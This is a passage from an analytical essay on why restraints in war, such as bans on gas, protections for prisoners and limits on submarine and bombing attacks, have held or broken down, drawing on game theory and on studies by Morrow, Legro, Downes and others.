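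| Syrian government against rebels and civilians, mostly 2013–18 | Sarin and chlorine | Hardly | None for most civilians |
| Russia against Ukraine, since 2022 (Russia denies it) | Tear gas and chloropicrin | No known stock | Masks, though troops cannot wear them all day |

The journalist Zach Dorfman writes in Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018) that gas disappeared from wars between great powers, and that the weaker a country was, the more likely another state was to use gas there.

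The most telling evidence is that governments that gassed weaker enemies held back against stronger ones. Italy gassed Ethiopians but not the British in North Africa. Japan used gas in China but not against American forces. Iraq used it for years against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens, but not against the American-led coalition in 1991. Neither the governments' morals nor their armies' general dislike of gas can explain these differences.

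Deterrence and low utility can both explain why gas was not used against Britain and the United States. Both countries could retaliate, but they also had masks and better armies, so gas would have done them less harm. The two explanations predict the same behaviour in nearly every case, because the countries rich enough to retaliate are also rich enough to protect their soldiers.

However, an enemy that can't retaliate with gas will not necessarily be attacked with it. Price and Tannenwald list wars in which one side did not use gas even though it had no need to fear gas in return, including Korea and the French wars in Indochina and Algeria. Their list is too broad, since it includes Vietnam, where American troops used tear gas to drive enemy soldiers out of tunnels, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, where Devereaux thinks Soviet forces probably did use chemical weapons. Still, if gas were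 both cheap and useful against anyone who couldn't respond in kind, there should have been more attacks.

Users of chemical weapons also tended to have poor alternatives. When Iraq's attempt at a war of movement failed, its army used gas to stop massed Iranian infantry, and later to help open the way for its own attacks. Like the Germans in 1918, it contaminated enemy artillery positions and roads. In Syria, the government was short of modern bombs and soldiers. Devereaux points out that its commanders were comparing gas with barrels of explosives and scrap metal, so gas could seem worthwhile without being very effective.

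Italy and Iraq also faced few consequences for using chemical weapons. The League of Nations had already imposed weak sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia, and lifted them in 1936 after Italy had won. Iraq's attacks on Iran did lead the UN, as Zanders recounts, to give its secretary-general a mechanism in 1987 for investigating reports of chemical attacks, with the Geneva Protocol as its legal foundation. But the inquiries did not stop Iraq, which gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 and killed thousands.

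The reaction to the use of gas in Syria was stronger. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the American government threatened air strikes. In *The World's Red Line* (2013), Price observes that gas moved the government to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed over its declared stock. In *Taboo or not taboo* (2013), Price argues that the attack strengthened the taboo, since both sides denied responsibility for the attack and most governments condemned it.

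Events over the next few years contradicted him. Syrian forces dropped chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, and used sarin again in 2017. Denials are also weak evidence that a rule restrains anyone, because a government risks little by denying an attack, though they do show that it expects an admission to hurt it.

### Tear gas and choking agents in Ukraine

Russia's reported use of chemicals in Ukraine is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that gas is useful only in wars between weak armies. In 2020 Devereaux saw no sign that Russia was preparing to use chemical weapons in battle. Ukraine now says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022. *Over 13,300 cases of russia’s use of chemical agents on the battlefield*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that such attacks were mostly occasional in 2023 and increased sharply from 2024.

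These counts come from one of the belligerents, but other evidence supports the general picture. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, sent samples from the front to independent laboratories and reported that two of them had found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade from a Ukrainian trench and in the soil beside it (OPCW, 2024). In its second report, the OPCW (2025) confirmed more such grenades near the front, and Ukraine says that a third visit also led to a finding of CS. Police may use CS on rioters, but the convention forbids it as a method of warfare. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* notes that the second report did not identify who had used the CS.

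The accusation that Russia has used stronger agents rests on intelligence. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025) reports that Dutch and German agencies had confirmed Russian use of chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent that can kill in enclosed spaces. The agencies concluded that using both chemicals had become standard practice and that Russia's military leadership supported it.

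Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine in turn. *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Aleshin, 2026), a Russian state media report, relays Moscow's claim that Ukrainian forces used chloropicrin twice in 2026. In November 2026 Ukraine circulated its own investigation of a grenade that it says a Russian drone dropped into a trench in September 2024. Russia's envoy called the evidence fabricated, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026). *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that the OPCW said the investigation's methods met its technical standards, and that 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop.

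Very few people have died directly from these chemicals. Ukraine told the OPCW that more than 6,900 attacks between February 2023 and February 2025 had led over 2,160 soldiers to seek medical care and killed three. But poisoning deaths understate the weapon's effect. The Dutch Ministry of Defence says the gas drives soldiers out of cover, where ordinary weapons kill them, and that far more have died this way than from the gas itself.

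Gas fits this kind of fighting unusually well. The front moves slowly, so contaminated ground is less of a problem for the attacker. A drone can drop a grenade into a particular dugout, so the wind matters less and a few grams are enough, where the armies of 1915 needed tons. Tear gas is cheap and easy to obtain. This does not conflict with Devereaux's reasoning about lethal gas, which explicitly left out milder agents, but it limits how far his conclusion applies.

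British and American sanctions over the practice have not ended it. Russia was already under heavy sanctions for the invasion. Devereaux makes a similar point about Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, who could gamble that using gas would not isolate him much further. A state that depended on foreign goodwill would have had more to lose.

### A limit that cost little

The evidence mostly goes against the first premise when strong armies fought each other. The chemical weapons they gave up could help at the margin, but explosives usually worked better. Competition therefore put little pressure on the limit, so its survival in Europe can't refute the claim that competition destroys limits that matter.

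The United States and Russia refused to give up landmines and cluster bombs, but both agreed to destroy their chemical stockpiles. Devereaux concludes that states ban weapons only once they are nearly useless, and that campaigns against effective ones will probably never succeed. The contrast is good evidence that these governments expected little from gas. Law and opinion may still have contributed, because a government with an unhelpful weapon can simply keep it. It doesn't have to sign a treaty, let inspectors into its factories and spend billions on disposal. We also can't tell from gas alone what happens to limits on weapons that armies badly want.

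Keeping a limit can also reduce what an army gives up by keeping it. An army that expects never to use gas trains few specialists, fills few shells and writes no plans. If a leader later asks whether gas would help, the staff can truthfully answer "not much". British planners found in 1944 that gas would be of little use, which may have been partly a result of the 1925 ban.

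## Prisoners of war and the threat of retaliation

Limits on the treatment of prisoners are a harder test of restraint than limits on gas, because an army can gain a good deal by treating prisoners badly. Prisoners need food and guards, they may know the enemy's plans, and a ruthless captor can work them to death. During part of the First World War, Austria-Hungary spent more on its 1.8 million prisoners than on explosives. Many captors have still kept their prisoners alive, and the usual explanation is that they feared the enemy would retaliate against the prisoners it held.

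### Keeping a limit without a referee

Game theorists study this situation with the prisoner's dilemma, which takes its name from a story about two criminal suspects and has nothing to do with war. Suppose two belligerents decide each month whether to treat their prisoners decently. One side's payoffs are:

| | Enemy keeps the limit | Enemy violates it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the limit** | 3 | 0 |
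| **Violate it** | 5 | 1 |

If the two sides choose only once, each does better by violating the limit. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side observes the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side violates it. Both therefore violate it and get 1, although both would have gotten 3 by observing it.

Repetition can change this. Let δ be the weight a government puts on next month compared with this month. If δ is 0.8, a point next month is worth 0.8 now, and a point the month after is worth 0.64. The weight is low if leaders are impatient or think the war is nearly over. Now suppose each side will respond to any violation by abusing prisoners for the rest of the war. The two choices are worth:

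Keep the limit: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Violate it now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the limit is at least as good as violating it if δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.8, keeping it is worth 15 and violating it is worth 9. At δ = 0.3, the values are about 4.3 and 5.4, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter violation.

The minimum δ rises with the gain from a violation. If a violation brought 9 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 0.75. Retaliation can therefore protect a limit even when breaking it would bring an advantage, but the larger the advantage, the more leaders must care about the future. The threat of retaliation also fails if both sides know which month will be the last. Neither side has anything to lose by violating the limit in that month, so both will do so regardless of what happened earlier. The prospect of a violation in the last month therefore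 can't deter one in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Wars rarely have a known end date, but an army that expects to win within weeks is in a similar position.

Even patient enemies may fail to cooperate if each expects the other to abuse prisoners whatever happens, because neither then gains by holding back. The same payoffs can therefore support restraint or mutual abuse. The political scientist James Morrow (2014) argues in *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century* that treaties help because when both sides ratify one, they create a shared expectation that they will follow it, backed by the threat of retaliation.

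### Mistakes and forgiveness

If retaliation is permanent, one unauthorized act or false report can end a limit. A guard may beat a prisoner against orders, or a newspaper may print a false story about a massacre. If each month carries a 5% chance of such an incident, and either side responds by giving up the limit for good, the limit has a 36% chance of lasting 20 months and an 8% chance of lasting 50.

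A milder strategy is tit for tat, in which a side keeps the limit at first and then copies the enemy's last move. But if one side violates the limit by mistake, the other retaliates the next month, the first retaliates the month after that, and so on. Each then averages 2.5 a month instead of 3. Another mistake may lead both sides to keep the limit again, or to violate it at once. If each side is as likely to keep the limit by mistake as to violate it by mistake, over a very long war they spend a quarter of the time in each of the four boxes of the table and average only 2.25, however rare the mistakes are.

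Forgiveness helps end feuds that begin with a mistake. If each side overlooks a violation one time in three, such a feud ends after two retaliations on average. Forgiving more often is risky, because a patient enemy could start violating the limit every other month. It would get 5 in the month of the violation, then behave well the next month and get 3 if forgiven and 0 if not. If g is the chance of forgiveness, its expected total over two months is 5 + 3g, compared with 6 for steady restraint, so cheating gains more once g is above one third.

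Another way to forgive is to retaliate for a fixed time. If each violation leads to two months of mutual abuse before both sides start afresh, the violator loses 2 in each of those months. This deters violations only if δ is at least about 0.62, compared with 0.5 for permanent retaliation. Forgiving mistakes in this way therefore weakens the threat, and it works only between enemies who expect to face each other for some time.

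Many of the mistakes in war come from soldiers. In *Modeling Minutia*, Morrow (2009) imagines soldiers from two armies meeting in random pairs, each deciding whether to obey the rules. Some are tempted to break them, and others will break them in self-defence if being the victim is bad enough. For example, a soldier who has heard that the enemy fakes surrenders may shoot men with their hands up, though he would rather take them prisoner. The government can deter its soldiers by monitoring and punishing them, but it has to pay for the monitoring and loses the soldiers it locks up. In Morrow's model, it doesn't try to deter them when violations are expensive to detect.

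### The record of twentieth-century wars

To test this reasoning against real wars, Morrow and Hyeran Jo collected evidence on wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow reported the results in draft book chapters for a New York University seminar, IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009).

Each case is one state's conduct towards one enemy on one of nine issues, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. The researchers scored how serious the violations were and how often they happened, each on a scale of one to four, using the most recent treaty as the standard even for earlier wars. They then sorted the cases into four levels. Leaving out declarations of war, they had evidence on 947 cases:

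| Level of compliance | What it means | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full | No reported violations | 385 (41%) |
| High | Minor violations, or occasional major ones | 306 (32%) |
| Low | Frequent major violations | 195 (21%) |
| None | So many major violations that the rule hardly mattered | 61 (6%) |

"High" is a generous label, since an army that sometimes shot its prisoners could qualify.

Compliance depended most on the issue. It was best for chemical and biological weapons, followed in order by ceasefires, conduct at sea, bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners and civilians. The best and worst differed by about one full level. Morrow attributes this to individual soldiers having more chances to break some rules than others. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner, for example, but soldiers can fire gas shells only if the army issues them.

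The ranking is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Armies may not have used gas because they saw little use for it. Morrow and Jo also counted a state as complying fully on gas if the specialist histories mentioned no use, and assumed that any state could have made some. Their figures for gas therefore don't separate states that held back from states that couldn't make gas or had no interest in using it.

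Enemies tended to behave alike. In the 533 pairings that Morrow compared, both sides were at the same level 54% of the time and more than one level apart only 7% of the time. This could happen without retaliation, because a bitter war may make both armies cruel. The timing of violations is better evidence of retaliation. After one side's first violation, the other had almost a five-in-six chance of committing its own within five days, and a 95% chance within a month. Some of these responses may still be coincidences, since two armies that have just begun fighting can both start committing violations in the same week.

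Full compliance was only slightly more common when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty (42% of cases) than in other cases (39%). But after adjusting for the issue and other factors, Morrow found that joint ratification made responses to the enemy's conduct 28% to 162% stronger, depending on the comparison. Two states bound by the same treaty are somewhat more likely to comply fully, but they also retaliate more strongly once one of them breaks it. Joint ratification did most to restrain belligerents on issues where individual soldiers have the most freedom to act, such as the treatment of prisoners and civilians. For gas, ceasefires, bombing and conduct at sea, it helped only by discouraging initial violations, and did not improve compliance once violations began. On these issues, both sides complied fully in 57% of cases if both had ratified and in 37% if neither had.

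Democracies that had ratified a treaty behaved better than those that had not, even towards enemies that had not ratified it. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of any group. Their bombing campaigns account for about a third of that effect, since no treaty on bombing had come into force. For other governments, ratifying made little difference unless the enemy had ratified too.

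Violations also came early. The daily risk of a first violation fell by more than a third in the first ten days of a war, by more than half in the first month and by about seven eighths in the first year. Morrow concludes that a government that sees an advantage in breaking a rule breaks it quickly. The falling risk doesn't necessarily mean that limits grow stronger over time. The belligerents most inclined to break a rule do so at the start, so those still keeping it a year later were probably more restrained all along.

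The IILJ draft lists only nine cases in which a side was the first to commit serious violations after more than a year of fighting. That side was clearly losing in only one of them, although people often expect a desperate loser to break the rules late in a war. In that case, the retreating Serbian army marched about 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners across the Albanian mountains in late 1915 as winter approached, and many died.

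Morrow found very few belligerents that held back while the enemy committed frequent major violations. Most of them lacked the means to respond; North Korea, for example, could not bomb American cities. A handful chose restraint, including the UN forces in Korea, who cared for enemy wounded despite North Korean and Chinese abuses. Morrow also found little evidence that states punish a violation of one rule by breaking another. That may help explain why Britain and Germany kept feeding captured airmen while they were bombing each other's cities.

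### Germany and the western Allies

Reciprocity can protect prisoners only if each side holds something the other values and can find out what the other is doing. Leaders must control their soldiers, or they cannot keep their promises. Both sides must also expect the war to last long enough for retaliation to hurt.

Britain and Germany met these conditions for most of the Second World War. Each held prisoners from the other and had a disciplined army, and Swiss diplomats and Red Cross delegates visited the camps. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's finished book, Chilton reports that about 100,000 prisoners from the western powers, or 4%, died in German camps.

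The system came under strain after the Allied raid on Dieppe in August 1942. German troops captured about 2,000 men, mostly Canadians, and found a British order to tie prisoners' hands to stop them destroying their papers. When Germany threatened to chain the men from Dieppe, the War Office denied that anyone had tied up German prisoners. It promised to cancel any such order, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *The Dieppe Raid* (1942), and Germany dropped the matter.

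A month later, British commandos raided the Channel Island of Sark. German authorities found that the raiders had tied the hands of several German engineers and then shot them as they tried to escape. Malpass (2016), in a thesis on British attitudes to German prisoners, reports that Germany then shackled 1,376 prisoners. When Britain said it would chain an equal number of Germans, the German High Command warned that it would respond by chaining three times as many. The British cabinet went ahead anyway.

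Much of the dispute was about what counted as a violation. The War Office said the Geneva Convention did not explicitly forbid tying a man's hands on the battlefield, and that doing so was kinder than shooting him. The British government thought Germany had committed the first real violation by punishing men in its camps, while the German government thought Britain had committed it at Dieppe and Sark.

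Churchill was in a weak position. He had already concluded from a study of the previous war that Britain should avoid reprisals, because Hitler's government would go further than the British public would tolerate. Letters to newspapers mostly opposed the shackling. Malpass quotes one from a retired naval commander who thought it wrong to punish helpless prisoners and suggested "the complete wiping out of a small city" instead. Few readers seem to have agreed with him, but his letter shows that a person could accept the limit on harming prisoners while rejecting the limit on killing civilians.

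Switzerland proposed that all the governments remove the shackles on 15 December. Britain and Canada did so on 12 December, but Germany carried on, as the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament the following April (*Shackling of Prisoners*). Germany quietly stopped in late 1943 after a suggestion from the Red Cross, according to Legion Magazine. The ICRC's *The Shackling of Prisoners* credits constant Red Cross efforts with breaking the cycle. Britain's decision to stop without waiting for Germany probably mattered as well, because it settled who would go first and left Germany with no Allied shackling to retaliate against.

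The dispute did lasting harm. On 18 October 1942, while it was still going on, Hitler secretly ordered his forces to kill captured commandos, even those who surrendered. Some historians date the end of the "gentleman's war" between Britain and Germany to this period. In March 1944, after a mass escape from the camp Stalag Luft III, the Gestapo shot 50 recaptured Allied airmen on Hitler's orders. Britain did not kill German prisoners in return, and the camp visits and parcels continued.

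### The eastern front and the Pacific

By Chilton's figures, about three million Soviet prisoners died in German camps, 57% of those captured. Germany had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not. Chilton presents the contrast as the clearest illustration of Morrow's argument that Germany matched the restraint of enemies that had committed to the rules and ignored the rules towards one that hadn't.

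The Soviet Union's failure to ratify the 1929 Geneva Convention explains only a little of how Germany treated Soviet prisoners. In July 1941 the Soviet government offered to observe the older Hague rules on prisoners if Germany did the same, and Germany refused. About two million Soviet prisoners had died by early 1942, mostly from hunger, disease, cold and shooting. German leaders expected to win quickly, so they had little fear of later retaliation against their own men. They also wanted the land and planned to let many of the people on it starve. The payoffs above assume that both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual abuse. Hitler's government does not seem to have had that preference in the east, and if it didn't, threats against German prisoners were unlikely to help.

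Japan had signed the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war without ratifying it. More than a quarter of its British and American prisoners died. The Allies could gain little by threatening to retaliate, because few Japanese soldiers surrendered and their government treated capture as a disgrace. Allied troops were also less willing to take prisoners in the Pacific than in Europe.

The IILJ draft opens with a killing from the last day of that war. In June 1945 American bombers had burned 22% of the buildings in Fukuoka. On 15 August, after hearing the emperor announce the surrender on the radio, a group of officers took 17 captured American airmen out of the city and beheaded them. Colonel Yoshinao Sato, who led them, later testified that the Japanese law on captured airmen was meant to discourage air raids. By the time of the killings, the raids had ended and Japan could lose nothing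 further in battle, but the officers could still be put on trial. An American military commission sentenced Sato to death, and General MacArthur commuted the sentence to hard labour for life.

### Prisoners in the war in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine appear to meet the conditions for reciprocity. The 1949 Geneva Conventions bind both, each holds thousands of the other's soldiers, and the war has lasted for years. They have also successfully negotiated prisoner exchanges, including one in May 2025 in which each side handed over 1,000 people, most of them soldiers, over three days.

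This has not protected Ukrainians in Russian captivity. In February 2025 the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine said they had recorded 79 executions of captured Ukrainian soldiers, in 24 incidents, since the end of August 2024. They also documented one case from 2024 in which Ukrainian forces killed a wounded Russian soldier. In earlier UN interviews, nearly all the returned Ukrainian prisoners described torture, often in several prisons over many months. About half the Russian prisoners interviewed described torture or other abuse, mostly before they reached an official camp, where it generally stopped.

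The Ukrainian violations look like the ones Morrow attributes to individual soldiers, which happen near the front and stop when officials take charge of the prisoners. The abuse of Ukrainian prisoners continues inside Russian state prisons, so poor discipline at the front can't be the main cause. Russia has kept UN monitors out of these prisons, which makes violations harder to see.

Ukraine could retaliate against the Russian prisoners it holds but mostly has not. Retaliating would risk the weapons and money it depends on from foreign governments. Ukraine may also hope that decent treatment will encourage more Russians to surrender. But if Russia expects this restraint to continue no matter what Russia does, it has little reason to fear for its own captured soldiers, as happens in the game when one side forgives too much.

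### Other explanations

One objection to Morrow's findings is that states may ratify only the treaties they already intend to keep. A peaceful government with a well-trained army gives up nothing by signing a convention on prisoners, because it would have treated them well anyway. Morrow accepts much of this. His earlier article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), treats a democracy's ratification as a signal that it intends to comply. The signal is useful even if ratification changes nobody's intentions, because the enemy learns that its own restraint is likely to be reciprocated.

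Good intentions alone also can't explain why retaliation is stronger when both sides have ratified. But states don't ratify treaties at random, so no statistical adjustment can fully separate the effect of the treaty from the character of the states that join. Chilton points out that 196 countries are now party to the 1949 conventions, so membership no longer distinguishes sincere states from the rest.

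The political scientist Geoffrey Wallace offers a different explanation of who abuses prisoners, based on the type of war and the captor's territorial aims. He studied 79 wars between 1898 and 2003, counting only states that took prisoners and could set their own policy. He rated each state's abuse as low, medium or high, according to the worst of six practices, including execution, torture and hard labour. For an average case in his data, the chance of high abuse was 31%. Wars of attrition made high abuse about twice as likely, and attempts to annex the enemy's territory made it about three times as likely. Wallace told Rutgers Today that captured soldiers are especially dangerous to a conqueror because they can later lead a resistance.

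Wallace also found that democracies were half as likely as autocracies to commit the worst abuse. The effect of both sides holding prisoners was similar in size but narrowly missed statistical significance. Treaty ratification by both sides was associated with less abuse, but the evidence was weak. Wars after 1949 had more abuse than earlier ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Geneva Conventions steadily made captors more humane.

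These results fit the eastern front better than a treaty-based account does, since Germany was fighting there for territory. They are weaker evidence against reciprocity. In Wallace's data, a state was more than twice as likely to abuse prisoners severely if its own soldiers had suffered high abuse. He told Rutgers Today that democracies treat prisoners better mainly because their leaders answer to voters and so worry more about retaliation against their own troops. If he is right, the type of government matters largely because it determines how much leaders fear retaliation.

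American policy changed as this would predict. During the Vietnam War, the United States gave captured Viet Cong fighters prisoner-of-war status, although the Viet Cong did not follow the rules themselves. After the attacks of September 2001, it refused that status to the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Peeler argues in *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* that the policy changed because the Taliban and al-Qaeda held hardly any Americans, whereas in Vietnam, officials worried about Americans in enemy hands and hoped that good treatment would bring the same in return.

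## Why limits on submarines, bombing and landmines were dropped

Britain and Germany kept most of each other's captured soldiers alive during the Second World War, but they quickly broke other promises. In 1936 both had reaffirmed a rule that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the people on board to safety. When the war began, they agreed not to bomb undefended cities and civilians. The submarine rule lasted a few weeks, and the limit on bombing lasted less than a year. Both limits ended before either side had lost the war, so these are cases of abandonment rather than selection.

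One explanation is that armed services drop limits on the kinds of fighting they already prefer. Another is that governments drop limits when a long war makes them desperate.

### Three limits between the same two enemies

*Cooperation under Fire* (Legro, 1995) compares how Britain and Germany handled submarine attacks on civilian ships, the bombing of cities, and the use of gas. The enemies and the stakes were the same in all three cases, so those factors can't explain why only the limit on gas survived.

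Legro weighed three possible causes. The first is relative advantage, the idea that a belligerent breaks a limit if it expects to gain more than its enemy and otherwise keeps it. The second is the strength of the legal norm, which he judged in a 1997 article, "Which Norms Matter?", by how precisely the norm defined what was forbidden, how long it had lasted and how widely states accepted it. By these standards, the submarine rules were the strongest of the three limits and the limit on bombing, which had no treaty behind it, was the weakest. The third cause, and Legro's own explanation, is military culture, meaning a service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight.

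| Limit and country | Relative advantage predicts | Norm strength predicts | Military culture predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, Germany | Break it, at least once it had enough boats | Keep it | Break it | Largely broke it by October 1939 |
| Submarines, Britain | Keep it | Keep it | Keep it | Kept it until spring 1940 |
| Bombing, Germany | Break it | Break it | Keep it | Ignored British raids in May 1940, but bombed London from September |
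| Bombing, Britain | Keep it | Break it | Break it | Broke it in May 1940 |
| Gas, both | Unclear | Probably keep it | Keep it | Kept it |

The strength of a norm poorly explains when limits were dropped, since the strongest rule was dropped first. The idea that the side with the military advantage drops limits first predicts the opposite of what happened with bombing. On 7 May 1940 Churchill opposed unrestricted bombing because he thought Germany had the stronger air force, yet Britain approved a bombing offensive eight days later, while Germany held back.

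Military culture fits the evidence better. Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, had revived the First World War doctrine of attacking merchant shipping and taught his captains never to miss a chance to strike. The British navy regarded the battleship as the decisive weapon and the submarine as a tool for weaker powers. In the air the positions were reversed. The Royal Air Force (RAF) had believed since the 1920s that bombing an enemy's homeland could win a war, and its first leader, Hugh Trenchard, estimated that bombing's effect on morale was 20 times its material effect. The German air force planned mainly to support the army.

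Legro argues that these cultures did more than reflect each country's situation. Britain depended on sea trade, so it had good reason to disparage submarines. But until the late 1930s, he says, the British navy expected its main enemy to be Japan, which depended on shipping just as heavily. Britain couldn't afford enough battleships for a war in the Pacific, yet its navy never seriously considered a cheaper submarine blockade.

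### How an accident became a reason to escalate

Accidents are a good test of whether a military service wants to keep a limit, because someone has to decide how to interpret them. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) traces several accidents through British and German archives.

At the start of the war, Germany strictly ordered its submarines to obey the rules because Hitler hoped to avoid a conflict with Britain and the United States. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* northwest of Ireland, killing 112 people. The captain said he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser that was zigzagging without lights. Legro rejects both details, noting that the evening was clear and the submarine was close. He doubts that the captain meant to sink a passenger ship, but thinks the mistake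 was likely because the captain had been trained to attack and the navy had explained the procedures for sparing civilian ships only on the eve of war.

Britain called the sinking deliberate and responded with defensive measures, some of which Legro thinks violated the spirit of the rules. German submarine officers then used those measures to argue for unrestricted attacks.

British captains behaved differently. In December 1939 the submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* about 2,000 yards away. The *Salmon*'s captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the law required, but a German aircraft drove the submarine off. He had no special orders about the *Bremen* and reported that he considered himself bound by international law.

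In the air, Germany at first let British violations pass. British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May 1940, possibly without authority, and returned a few days later. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had panicked during the battle for France, and did not order retaliation. On 24 August, twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and hit the city instead, killing four people. Hitler was furious and transferred the crews to the infantry. Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin the next day. More raids on Berlin followed, and on 7 September Germany began the sustained bombing of London.

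Churchill may have known that the London raid was an accident. The damage was light, and British intelligence may have intercepted Hitler's order not to bomb the city, though the evidence for the interception is an uncorroborated interview. Some historians think Churchill wanted to provoke attacks on London to relieve the RAF's fighter bases. Legro finds little direct evidence of such a plan, and the bases were in less trouble on 24 August than two weeks later.

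Both armies disliked gas, and both explained away incidents that could have started a gas war. When Polish mustard gas killed several German soldiers in 1939, German commanders assumed Poland's leaders hadn't ordered its use, and General Franz Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. At Anzio in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical munitions and released a cloud that drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

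Legro scores seven situations of this kind, and military culture correctly predicts the outcome of all seven. The older theory, that armed forces always push for escalation once a war begins, predicts escalation in every one and is right about three. Seven is a small number, though, and Legro both developed the cultural theory and judged each service's culture.

The United States is a harder case for him. He says the American navy neglected the submarine between the wars, much as the British navy did, so it should have favoured restraint. But Washington ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Relative advantage explains this better than culture does. Japan depended on imported oil and other materials, and submarines were among the few American forces that could reach its shipping at once. Britain also eventually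 abandoned the submarine rules, so culture may determine when a limit is dropped more than whether it is dropped.

Armies can change their culture through training, and *Roots of Restraint in War* (ICRC, 2018) examines how. It covers state forces, including those of Australia and the Philippines, and several kinds of armed group. It found that training in the law worked best when it was intensive and when instructors tested soldiers under pressure. Soldiers also learn from their unit's habits, such as its songs and initiation rituals, which can undermine what they hear in class. The study recommends teaching the law together with the values behind it, because a soldier who thinks cruelty is beneath him has a reason to hold back even when nobody is watching. Much of this evidence concerns what soldiers say they believe, not what they do in battle. Still, it helps explain why late written instructions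 had so little effect on the captain of U-30.

### Long wars and wars for land

The other explanation also fits Britain in the summer of 1940. France had fallen, Britain had no army on the continent, and bombers were almost its only means of attacking Germany directly. In July Churchill wrote that Britain needed a devastating bomber attack on Germany, "without which I do not see a way through". He was looking for an option because of the military situation, and bombing was the one he had because of RAF culture.

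In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes (2006) tested this idea on wars between states from 1816 to 2003. He found that states were more likely to target enemy civilians in long wars of attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down. As losses grow, leaders look for ways to save their own soldiers and make the enemy give up. The other main predictor was an attempt to conquer and annex territory, where the remaining civilians may resist or later rebel. Downes illustrates the first pattern with Britain's naval blockade of Germany in the First World War, which aimed to starve the country into surrender.

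His data cover 100 wars. They record whether there is evidence that each government targeted civilians and, separately, low, medium and high estimates of civilian deaths, according to Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009).

In *Restraint or Propellant?* (2007), Downes found that democracies, too, killed more civilians in wars of attrition than in other wars, and that in wars of attrition they killed about as many as autocracies, or perhaps more. Leaders who answer to voters have good reason to protect their own captured soldiers, but the same pressure may lead them to attack enemy civilians if they think doing so will bring the troops home sooner.

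States don't have to be desperate to target civilians. In *Civilized Barbarism*, MacDonald studied 193 cases of colonial war from 1816 to 2003 and found that three quarters of the states involved targeted civilians. Many of these states were fighting far weaker opponents who didn't threaten their survival.

Treaties seem to have made little difference. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, estimated how many civilians each state intentionally killed in every war between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that countries bound by the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer than others, even when those countries were democracies or both sides had joined the treaty. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, in campaigns against guerrillas, in long wars, and when they had expansionist aims.

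Valentino and colleagues measured strategy as the share of each war that a belligerent spent on attrition or irregular fighting. The Boers, for example, scored 70% in the South African war of 1899–1902 because they switched to guerrilla tactics in its tenth month. The two world wars could have distorted the results, so the researchers repeated the analysis without them and got consistent results.

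The effect of a war's length is hard to interpret because a longer war gives an army more time to kill people, so total deaths would rise even if leaders grew no more desperate. Strategy is better evidence for the theory because it is only partly correlated with length. Some belligerents who planned a war of attrition lost quickly.

The finding that treaties had no effect also has limits. Almost every country has joined the Geneva Conventions since 1949, which leaves few non-members to compare with members. Morrow counted violations on several issues and found that ratification by both sides made each respond more strongly to the other's conduct. If treaties prevent some violations but also intensify retaliation, the two effects could partly cancel out in a count of deaths.

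Death counts are also unreliable. Strachan (2008), in *Victims of War*, notes that historians don't know civilian losses in the First World War even to the nearest million. Downes's main measure, whether a state targeted civilians at all, is less affected by this problem, but it doesn't distinguish a minor campaign from a huge one. He also leaves out belligerents he thinks had no ability to kill enemy civilians. This is sensible in principle, because inability isn't restraint, but Valentino and colleagues object that researchers can't judge that ability objectively. Despite these differences, they say most of their findings agree with his.

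Morrow's data appear to contradict the desperation theory more directly. Most first violations in the wars he studied came early, and of the nine first offenders that acted late, only one was clearly losing. The findings differ partly because Morrow counted many kinds of violations, including those by individual soldiers, while Downes studied government policy. A government can also be desperate without being close to defeat. Germany was in that position at the start of 1917, when its armies still occupied Belgium and much of northern France.

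### Germany's submarine decision of 1917

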